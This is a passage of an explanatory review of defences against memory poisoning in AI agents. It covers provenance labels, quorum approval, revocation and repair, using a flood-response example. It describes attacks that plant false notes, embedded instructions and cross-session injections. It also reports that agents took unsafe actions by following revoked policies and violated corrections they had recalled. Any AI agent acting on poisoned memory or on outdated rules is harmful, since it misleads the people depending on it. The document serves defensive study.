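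PPMF fails safely when records are missing but not when they are false. With 20% of the provenance data missing, no attack succeeded, though the agent completed only 81.4% of the harmless tasks. When 10% of confirmations were forged, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

### Approval by one user, then by a quorum

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) restricts what the agent can read as well as what it can do. The planning model never receives unapproved outside content. It gets an opaque reference, much like a variable in FIDES, while a second model without tools searches the stored text. When the planner tries to use that text, a confirmation screen shows the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction. A person or a checking model then accepts or rejects the value. Acceptance creates a trusted copy for one tool and leaves the original untrusted.

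Jiang and colleagues tested this on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark that plants an instruction in one session and triggers it in another. With four planning models, no attack succeeded when a language model did the screening, and at most 10% succeeded when the screen accepted everything. The screening models wrongly rejected between 8% and 32% of harmless values.

Approving every value takes effort, so PerMIT lets users share approvals:

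1. A shared entry starts out unconfirmed, and each user who needs it accepts or rejects it on their own screen.
2. Each identity counts once, and only for that exact content and tool.
3. After enough acceptances (ten in the live tests), the entry becomes "community-confirmed" and later users can skip the screen.
4. A qualifying rejection pauses this process and starts a panel. Its members are the next eligible users who need the entry, up to 31 of them. Twenty acceptances clear the entry and 12 rejections remove it.

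Jiang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the chance that a poisoned entry gets through in one attempt. In simplified form, it is:

(1 − q)^(N − f) + P(at least m − f of the k − f honest panellists accept the entry)

Here q is the chance that an honest reviewer catches the poison, N is the quorum, f is the number of identities the attacker controls, k is the panel's size and m is the number of acceptances needed to clear an entry. The first term covers entries that nobody challenges, and the second covers entries that a panel wrongly clears.

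The reviewers' accuracy matters more than their number. If an attacker controls three identities, the limit with the live settings is about 0.1% when honest reviewers catch 70% of poison and 2.3% when they catch 60%. Doubling the quorum to 20 would lower the 2.3% only to about 2.2%, because the panel's errors don't depend on the quorum.

Jiang and colleagues found in simulations that the risk rises when reviewers make the same mistakes. Yet each of their live communities of 12 to 90 agents used a single model family for every role. None of the 12 injections they planted became community-confirmed, but 12 attempts are too few to rule out a success rate of 20%. The payloads were also direct injections, which are easier to recognise than a plausible falsehood about a bridge.

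In the largest communities, the shared knowledge raised Kimi K2.5's average score on new telecom support tasks from 0.79 to 0.89. All three models tested scored slightly higher using shared knowledge without the quorum filter, so the filter may have removed some helpful entries.

PerMIT's approvals are reusable, which could be dangerous in a flood. If the officer approves "Mill Lane" for the tool that reopens roads, the agent could reopen Mill Lane again the next day without another approval, even though the road may be under water by then. TMA-NM's single-use authorisation avoids this but requires more approvals.

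### What the proofs cover

| System | What the proof establishes | What it assumes | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TMA-NM | No untrusted item can trigger a consequential action without two independent trusted confirmations or a fresh user authorisation. A computer checked all 3,270 reachable states of a model with three memory slots and up to two sessions | Every channel has the correct label, and the confirming sources are independent | False content in replies. The extension to systems of any size rests partly on an argument by hand |
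| PPMF | A note from a low-authority source can't by itself authorise a high-risk action. This is a proof sketch that no computer has checked | Source, confirmation and risk records are correct, and the software matches notes to actions correctly | Harm from a series of low-risk actions, and memory that several users share |
| PerMIT | Each value that reaches a sensitive tool is one the user typed or accepted exactly for that tool. Hidden memory can't change the agent's behaviour unless it changes what the screen displays. The proof checker Lean 4 verified both results for one user and runs of any length | Labels are correct, stored items don't change, displays are accurate, and an acceptance reflects what the user intends | The quorum, the panel and the limit on poisoned entries, which Jiang and colleagues prove on paper |

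Louck's model also shows why an item's origin has to be recorded at the start. When the model omitted that record, the checker found a sequence of steps in which an untrusted item triggers an action. For defences that rely on content or derivation links, the sequence is short: the agent stores an untrusted item, paraphrases it and acts on it.

None of these proofs establishes that a particular product follows the model or that an approved claim is true.

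### Do information-flow systems fail here?

In Louck's table, information-flow control did no better than no defence. That row represents systems such as CaMeL and FIDES, so the result could suggest that their approach doesn't work for agents with memory.

Jiang and colleagues reply that the baseline treated retrieved memory as trusted, so its failure doesn't show that every version of CaMeL or FIDES would fail. Louck's appendix confirms that the baseline assumed nobody had tampered with the memory, so a retrieved note had no untrusted label and the software had nothing to block. Louck describes this assumption as the best case for such systems, but it effectively disabled the defence in a test of poisoned memory.

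The result is still a fair warning to developers who add memory to a system built for single sessions and don't store the labels. It is weak evidence against information-flow control itself, because TMA-NM also uses information-flow control but keeps its labels in memory, and it stopped every attack in the same test. A direct comparison would require testing CaMeL and FIDES with stored labels, which neither Louck nor Xu and colleagues did.

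### False notes that lead to wrong answers

Controls on an agent's actions don't prevent a false entry in its memory from making an answer wrong. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) measured this effect with LongMemEval, a benchmark that hides the answer to each question in a long history of chats. For each of 120 questions, a model wrote three short exchanges asserting a wrong answer, such as that a user with 20 Spotify playlists had 15. These 360 exchanges made up 1.2% of the memory and cut the share of correct answers from 85% to 30%.

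A four-stage screening system checked every note before storing it and rejected none of the 360. The false notes contained no instructions, so there was nothing in their wording for the system to detect. It did better against indirect prompt injections, catching 83.2% of them in its strongest configuration while wrongly flagging 3.5% of harmless texts that contained suspicious words.

Karunanidhi's system also used provenance when it chose which notes to retrieve. It added a score for similarity to the question and a score for trust, each multiplied by a weight, along with some smaller terms. Trusted notes scored 0.7 for trust and untrusted ones scored 0. If the other terms are equal, a trusted note ranks higher only while the untrusted note's advantage in similarity is less than:

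0.7 × trust weight / similarity weight

With the system's default weights of 0.15 and 0.60, the trust score could offset an advantage of at most 0.175. The false notes had an advantage of 0.32 because they reused the questions' wording, so the trust score made almost no difference. Weights of 0.35 and 0.45 raised the limit to 0.544.

| Test | Correct without trust weighting | Correct with the higher trust weight |
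| --- | --- | --- |
| False notes are the only untrusted notes | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| False notes among many harmless untrusted notes | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| No attack, but the notes with the answer are untrusted | 85.8% | 4.2% |

The 70% result makes the weighting look better than it is, because the harmless untrusted notes never contained the answer and removing them also removed distractions. In the last test, the agent retrieved no note containing the answer for any question. It mostly declined to answer instead of inventing something, but its memory had become almost useless. For the flood agent, this weighting could hide the first-time caller's report of a crack under the bridge, since no trusted feed covers the bridge.

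Karunanidhi concludes that no trust weight of this kind worked well in the system, and suggests limiting the number of untrusted notes retrieved instead. Nobody has tested this, and the limit would be hard to choose. The search returned 15 notes per question and the attack planted three, so a limit of three could have let in all the false notes. Those false notes could also have filled the places meant for honest callers. Separate limits for each feed might help by stopping social posts from crowding out emergency calls.

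### Claims that change between agents

A claim can also lose its label, and its meaning, as agents pass it along. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) sent claims through chains of five agents. The claims came from a fact-checking dataset that labeled them as having too little evidence to judge. Each agent had to write a concise "verified" summary for the next, although none received new evidence.

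The agents passed on plain text in one version and a structured record in the other, with separate fields for the claim, its support status, its source, the evidence and its history. Some chains used one model throughout, and others used five models in a fixed order. All the models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. A separate model compared each output with the original claim.

| After five agents | Same model, plain text | Same model, structured | Five models, plain text | Five models, structured |
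| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same meaning as the original | 62.67% | 96.95% | 31.33% | 95.73% |
| Original claim plus new information | 14.67% | 0.49% | 28.93% | 0.67% |
| Contradicts the original | 11.37% | 1.57% | 20.67% | 2.07% |
| Average share of unsupported details | 31.1% | 2.1% | 59.0% | 2.9% |

In the mixed plain-text chain, the share of claims with the same meaning fell most at the fourth agent, from 79.27% to 41.60%. That agent always used Mistral 7B, so the experiment can't separate the model's effect from the effect of its position.

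The comparison also can't show how much of the improvement came from the provenance. A field reserved for the claim may encourage a model to copy the claim, even without a support status beside it. A third version with a claim field and no provenance would have tested this. Copying is also easier than combining many reports into one digest, as the partner agency's agent does.

The models didn't always preserve the provenance fields. In the mixed chain, only 64.60% of the fourth agent's outputs kept them all intact. The figure rose to 99.93% for the fifth agent, but Cao and Dou compared each output only with the record received by the agent that produced it, so the increase doesn't mean that lost information came back.

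As with citations, the partner agency's software could copy the provenance fields, so "bridge reopened" would still be marked as unverified when it reached the flood agent.

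## Ageing, expired and withdrawn information

A claim can become unreliable even if its label survives every summary and handover. The claim "Bridge open" was true at 09:40 but expired when the police closed the bridge at 14:10. A hoaxer's claim was never true, so when someone exposes the hoax, the agent has to withdraw the claim and recheck any conclusions based on it.

### When a claim was true, observed and received

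Suppose the police close Mill Lane at 12:00. At 12:40 a resident photographs the barrier and a notice giving the closing time, and the agent receives the photograph at 13:30. The agent should store all three times. Engineers call a database bi-temporal if it keeps the period when a fact was true separately from the period when the database held it as true. For Mill Lane, the records might look like this:

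| Status | True from | True until | Observed | Received |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open | Before 09:40 | 12:00 | 09:40 | 09:40 |
| Closed | 12:00 | No end yet | 12:40 | 13:30 |

If the agent sent an ambulance down Mill Lane at 13:00, these records show that the road was closed and that the agent had not yet received the photograph. If the agent had instead overwritten "open" with "closed", its decision would look reckless. Some memory systems for agents already store much of this. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes Zep and its engine Graphiti, which record when each fact became true, when it stopped being true and where it came from.

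The agent can also use the "true until" field to distinguish expired claims from withdrawn ones. When Mill Lane closes at 12:00, the agent enters that time, and its conclusions about the morning remain sound. If the report that Mill Lane was open had been a hoax, the agent would have to mark the claim as false from the start and recheck those conclusions too.

### How uncertainty grows with age

An old measurement can still be useful if the agent gives it less weight. For a quantity that drifts unpredictably, a simple rule is:

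variance now = variance when measured + growth per hour × age in hours

Suppose a gauge reading has a variance of 0.04, and unpredictable changes in the river add 0.05 an hour.

| Age of reading | Variance | Typical error | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New | 0.04 | 0.20 m | 25 |
| 1 hour | 0.09 | 0.30 m | 11 |
| 3 hours | 0.19 | 0.44 m | 5 |
| 6 hours | 0.34 | 0.58 m | 3 |

If one gauge reports 3.0 metres at 09:00 and then loses its connection, and another reports 4.2 metres at 15:00, an average that ignores the readings' age is 3.6 metres. With weights that decrease with age, the average is 4.07 metres.

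The rate at which uncertainty grows has to match the river's conditions. In a dry week it might grow by only 0.001 an hour, and a six-hour-old reading would be almost as good as a new one. The rule also assumes that the river is as likely to fall as to rise. If the river has been rising by 20 centimetres an hour, a six-hour-old reading is 1.2 metres too low, about twice the typical error in the table. The agent should project the reading forward along the trend before adding the uncertainty.

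Yes-or-no claims also become less reliable with age. If an open road has a 5% chance of closing in each hour of a flood, the bridge, recorded as open at 09:40, has only a 76% chance of still being open at 15:00, before the agent considers any other evidence.

### Late readings and frozen feeds

A river reading taken at 14:00 may not arrive until 15:00. The agent shouldn't treat it as new, and ageing it by an hour can also give the wrong result. Suppose the agent already has an estimate for 14:00 with a variance of 0.04 and has received nothing since. By 15:00, the variances of the estimate and the late reading have both grown to 0.09. Merging the two as if they were independent would give a variance of 0.045. This is too low, because the river's movement between 14:00 and 15:00 affects both in the same way, so their errors are related.

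The correct method is to merge the reading with the estimate from 14:00, which gives 0.02, and then age the result to 0.07. The agent can do this only if it keeps its earlier estimates.

A frozen feed is harder to notice because its data looks fresh. When a gauge loses its connection, the device that forwards its readings may resend the last value every fifteen minutes with a new timestamp. If the agent counted eight copies as eight independent readings, it would lower its estimated variance from 0.04 to 0.005 while the real uncertainty grew. Web pages can have the same fault. For example, a news site may change "last updated" to 15:00 but leave a paragraph about the bridge unchanged since noon.

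A counter inside the gauge would expose the resent values, because it would stop advancing. It wouldn't expose the jammed gauge, which keeps taking new measurements and getting 2.9 metres each time. Eight identical readings in a row would suggest a jam if the river was rising, when such a run would be very unlikely. They would be much weaker evidence in a dry week. If consecutive readings match 90% of the time in those conditions, eight matches in a row would occur about 43% of the time.

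### Expiry times for different kinds of fact

Once a claim passes its expiry time, the agent should check it again before relying on it. The water level may need checking after half an hour and a road's status after an hour, while a weather warning has its own end time and the bridge's location hardly ever changes. When a claim expires, the agent should change its value to "unknown", because an expired report that the bridge is open isn't evidence that it has closed.

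*memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a common format for agent memory in which each record can have an expiry time. Developers can also write rules that forget, archive or demote records based on their age, type or confidence, or on how long ago the agent last used them. A rule based on last use would be risky for the county, because the evacuation plan may have gone unopened since the previous flood. Rules also need safe defaults. When Munirathinam tested connections to five memory systems, three treated an expiry rule with no conditions as matching every record.

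An agent may store a correction and still not follow it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes research in which agents usually violated a user's earlier correction even though they had recalled it. A check before each action is therefore safer than relying on the model to apply the newest rule.

### A discredited report that came back

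Declaring a source false doesn't withdraw its earlier reports. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies told policymakers in a joint assessment, the National Intelligence Estimate, that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile plants for making them. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found neither. A presidential commission examined the error in *Case Study: Iraq* (2005).

Almost all the information about the mobile plants came from an Iraqi codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed the results to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The DIA's human intelligence service regarded itself as a "conduit" and did not try to verify his claims. Analysts believed three other people had corroborated him.

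| Source | Contribution | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Curveball | About 100 reports, starting in 2000 | The CIA declared them fabricated and recalled them in May 2004 |
| A second asylum seeker | One report, in June 2001 | The source contradicted it in October 2003, but nobody recalled or corrected it |
| A source linked to the Iraqi National Congress, an opposition group | One report, that Iraq decided in 1996 to build mobile laboratories | The DIA issued a fabrication notice in May 2002 but did not recall the report |
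| A fourth source | One report, of units on trucks and railway cars | The commission's account is classified |

The May 2002 notice concerned the source, and the report stayed in circulation. Analysts began using it again in July, and it contributed to the October estimate. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell relied on the same four sources in a speech to the United Nations. Nobody had told Powell that one of them was a known fabricator. The commission concluded that a uniform rule requiring agencies to recall or reissue such reports could have prevented this.

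Withdrawing that one report would not have changed the conclusion, which still rested mainly on Curveball. A CIA official later told the commission that without him the assessment would have had one other human source and "not much more". Analysts had reasons to doubt him. In April 2002 a second foreign service, which still officially backed his reporting, warned that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. Aerial or satellite images showed a wall across a path that he said the mobile plants used, but analysts speculated that the wall was temporary and that Iraq had put it up to deceive them. The estimate described him as "credible", apparently meaning only that his reports were technically plausible. The Admiralty Code grades source and report separately to prevent that ambiguity.

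The flood agent can avoid the DIA's mistake if its software links every claim to its source. When the county exposes a hoaxer, the software can find and mark all of the hoaxer's claims, instead of only lowering the hoaxer's grade.

### Revoked records that agents still follow

Many memory systems keep an outdated fact and mark it as invalid, which preserves the history. The mark helps only if something then keeps the fact from reaching the agent. Shen and colleagues tested whether five systems (Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee) do this.

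The researchers stored an old policy and its replacement, asked an ordinary question and passed the text of the retrieved records to a model, which chose between a safe and an unsafe action. In eight of the nine scenarios, the old policy allowed something the new one prohibited, such as releasing software after only one person had reviewed it. The ninth used a stored instruction to grant access. Nine models from six companies made each decision ten times. In one version, the researchers themselves marked the old policy as revoked where the system allowed it. In the other, they supplied plain text describing the change, and the system had to recognise that the old policy no longer applied.

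The systems failed in three ways:

- **They never recorded the revocation.** Given only plain text, mem0, langmem and cognee recorded it in none of the nine scenarios.
- **They recorded it but hid it.** Zep marked the old policy in six scenarios but never showed the mark to the application.
- **They recorded and showed it but didn't enforce it.** Graphiti returned the marked policy by default, and mem0 did so when the researchers switched off its normal filter.

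The researchers could measure the full effect only for Graphiti and mem0, the two systems that returned a policy with a confirmed mark. Both ranked the revoked policy above its replacement in every scenario, perhaps because old policies used more absolute wording. Agents took the unsafe action in 44.2% of trials with Graphiti and 42.1% with mem0. Across models, the rate ranged from 15.0% for Grok-4-Fast to 60.0% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, and more capable models were not consistently safer.

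Agents chose the unsafe action in 81.0% of trials when the prompt contained no rule against it and in 12.9% when the prompt contained one. But the two sets of trials used different scenarios, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the rule alone. The table gives the combined results for each defence.

| Defence | Unsafe actions |
| --- | --- |
| None | 43.1% |
| Telling the model to ignore outdated facts | 37.2% |
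| Checking the chosen action afterwards | 18.1% |
| Removing marked records before the model reads them | 0% |
| Removing marked records and instructing the model | 0% |
| The researchers' guard | 0% |

The instruction probably helped so little because the model received neither the revocation marks nor the dates, so it had to guess which policy was current. The check on actions performed better, but in the study it had the text of the revoked policies, which a real system might not have.

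When Shen and colleagues marked the policy explicitly, langmem and cognee deleted the old version, and mem0 withheld it under its normal settings. Their statement that no system enforces revocation by default is therefore too broad. Failure was general only when the systems had to recognise the change from plain text, although that is how an agent would usually learn of one.

### Checking validity on every read

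The guard sits between the agent and its memory. It first removes records that the memory system has marked as revoked. Then it looks for pairs of records that share many words but contain opposite terms, different numbers or a different count of negations. If the timestamps show which record is older, it withholds that one and reports the reason to the application. Otherwise, it keeps both and reports the conflict. An earlier version treated the higher-ranked record as the newer one. On a system without timestamps, it removed the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%.

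The 0% in the table is weak evidence about the second step, because the guard could simply read the marks. The version in which the systems received only plain text is a better test. In that version, the guard prevented every unsafe action with mem0, but with Zep it reduced them only from 364 to 315 in 810 trials. Unsafe actions rose slightly with cognee (from 44 to 53) and Graphiti (from 81 to 83), because the guard sometimes mistook other pairs of records for an old policy and its replacement.

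Both the guard and the simpler filter have to cover every agent that reads the memory. In another experiment, a reviewing agent searched the same store as the agent whose decision it was checking. When the first agent chose the unsafe action, the reviewer independently chose it too in 96.3% of cases. Filtering every agent's reads eliminated these failures. Agents used a dangerous tool in 17.2% of runs with or without a safeguard on the tools, compared with 2.2% when the filter or guard removed the revoked policy first.

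A revoked policy can still lead to unsafe actions after it is filtered out if an agent has already acted on it and saved its decision. When the researchers stored such decisions as ordinary, current records, later agents took the unsafe action 71.6% to 83.1% of the time, even though the filter still removed the policy. When Graphiti processed the decisions in its usual way, it kept few of them as current, and the rate was 7.5% to 12.8%. For the flood agent, withdrawing "bridge open" would leave a note such as "ambulances use the bridge route" unchanged, so the agent also has to find and repair what it derived from the false claim.

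### Finding what a false claim affected

With a provenance record, software can trace a false claim forward to the summaries, notes and plans it may have affected. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) withdraws all of these before repairing any, so the agent can't use a bad note in the meantime. It then rebuilds each item from the remaining evidence and restores it only after checking it and everything it depends on. In tests, systems without this kind of repair left 69.8% to 94.3% of invalidated memory exposed, while MEMOREPAIR left none. However, the tests assumed a complete record of what had influenced what.

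When a fact is corrected, most of the stored conclusions that depend on it may still be correct. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave an assistant 24 facts, six of them wrong, and later corrected those six. In the meantime, the assistant answered yes-or-no questions and stored its conclusions. Leaving an outdated conclusion in memory after correcting its source reduced accuracy on later questions from 99.6% to 90.7%. Yet in one set of tests, only 682 of the 2,630 stored conclusions that depended on a corrected fact needed to change.

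Chae and colleagues therefore tested a shorter record, in which a language model listed only the inputs that materially supported each conclusion. For the longest chains of reasoning, this record covered about half of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact. But across all chain lengths, it covered 95% to 100% of the conclusions that were wrong, compared with about two-thirds for random records of the same size.

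The shorter record works if the inputs it lists are enough to guarantee the conclusion. Suppose a clear camera picture is enough to establish that the bridge is closed, and the police log also shows a closure. The agent can list the picture as the conclusion's only dependency. If the police withdraw their entry, the conclusion stands and the agent doesn't need to recheck it. But if the picture turns out to show another bridge, the agent has to reconsider all the available inputs, including the log, and record a new dependency.

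With this approach, the assistant had to recompute 44% to 57% fewer conclusions. The saving depends on conclusions having more evidence than they need. In a second test, where each answer came from a chain of lookups with no alternatives, nearly every lookup was needed. The method also suits yes-or-no conclusions better than probabilities, which can change whenever any input does. The county should keep the full provenance record for audits even if its repair software uses a shorter one.

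### Keeping what still has support

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, repair both an agent's memory and the answer it produced. After someone has identified a faulty memory, their software works in five steps:

1. It builds a graph connecting memories, claims, plans, tool calls and answers.
2. It follows the graph forward from the faulty memory.
3. It keeps any affected item that has separate support from an unaffected source.
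4. It deletes the faulty memory, disables unsupported notes and decides which steps to repeat.
5. It reruns only the steps needed for a corrected answer.

In 150 simulated shopping, travel and customer-support cases, this method corrected 85.3% of the answers and kept every good memory. Having a language model decide what to repair corrected 77.3% and took an average of 9.8 model calls per case instead of 5.7. Wiping the memory corrected only 40.7%.

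The repair didn't always last. When the researchers repeated the final question using the repaired memory, 26.6% of the corrected answers were wrong again, compared with 12.1% for the language model's repairs. The rate was 78.1% when the original fault was an outdated record. Repeating every eligible step lowered the overall rate to 7.1% but required 24 model calls per case. During a flood, the agent could make the quick repair first and the thorough one later.

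The support check in step 3 is also too lenient, a flaw that Wang and colleagues acknowledge and Chae and colleagues criticise. The check keeps an item if any unaffected source supports any part of it. Suppose a plan to send ambulances over the bridge requires both the bridge and Station Road to be open. If the claim about the bridge proves false, the check would still keep the plan because the claim about Station Road supports part of it. A provenance polynomial avoids this error because it multiplies inputs that are needed together. The remaining sources also have to be independent of the withdrawn one, or a copy of the withdrawn report could preserve its claim.

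### Measuring a clean-up

A repair can fail by leaving false material behind or by deleting too much. PurgeBench, a benchmark that Munirathinam developed, combines both in one score:

score = [2 × E × U / (E + U)] × R

E is the share of planted material removed, U is the share of useful memory kept, and R measures whether the planted material stays removed. Doing nothing makes E zero and deleting everything makes U zero, so both score 0. A repair that removed 80% of the planted material, kept 90% of the useful memory and had an R of 0.9 would score about 0.76.

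The benchmark plants 30 false or hostile entries in five classes: direct entries, entries with a disguised origin, dormant entries, harmful procedures, and instructions embedded in genuine memories from trusted sources. Of seven clean-up methods, deleting everything from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64. It removed the first four classes but none of the fifth. No automatic method removed the fifth class without also destroying the useful memory. Software that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036.

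When an entry contains embedded instructions, Munirathinam's tool sets the whole entry aside for a person to review. A future version might remove only the hostile part. The results are preliminary, because the same person designed the format, the tool and the benchmark. The county would also lose too much if it deleted everything from untrusted sources, since that would include every emergency call. It should delete only what came from the exposed hoaxer.

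*MemSecBench* (2026) has 310 cases that test both removal and the preservation of good memories. It judges a repair by the memory's final contents rather than by the agent's statement that it has deleted something. This is sensible because, as Ding and colleagues point out, a deleted fact may survive in logs, summaries, search indexes, cached prompts, shared memories and learned procedures.

Few researchers have worked on this problem. Ding and colleagues found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works they reviewed. This suggests that developers have far more guidance on storing and retrieving memories than on repairing them, although the review is not exhaustive and counts publications rather than products.

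### What repair cannot undo

Restoring an agent's memory doesn't undo what the agent has already done, such as sending an ambulance or giving a driver a false warning. *MemTX* (2026), a memory system with built-in repair, revokes false beliefs and sets summaries and shared copies aside until it can rebuild them. It records a duty to compensate for any reversible action and logs other actions as irreversible. The developer decides in advance whether each tool's actions are reversible, so the system can't represent a refund that becomes final after a few days. It also can't repair anything whose origin the agent never recorded.

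For the flood agent, compensating might mean sending the ambulance a new route and sending a correction to everyone who received the false report. The software therefore needs a list of recipients as well as a list of sources. If the county's report reached the partner agency, that agency has to correct its own records too.

Rollback can cause new harm. Ding and colleagues describe agents that return to an earlier state and repeat a request in slightly different words. The receiving system treats the reworded request as new, so the agent may make the same payment twice or reuse a single-use approval. The software should keep its record of completed actions outside the state it rolls back, and check that record before acting again.

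If the county trains a model on the agent's old notes, deleting a false note later also doesn't change what the model learned from it. The most dependable remedy is to return to a version of the model from before that training, or to train again without the note. Machine unlearning methods try to remove the influence of particular data with less computation, but it is hard to prove that none remains. The county can reduce the risk by choosing training material after the flood, when it has had time to check the notes, and by recording which ones it used.
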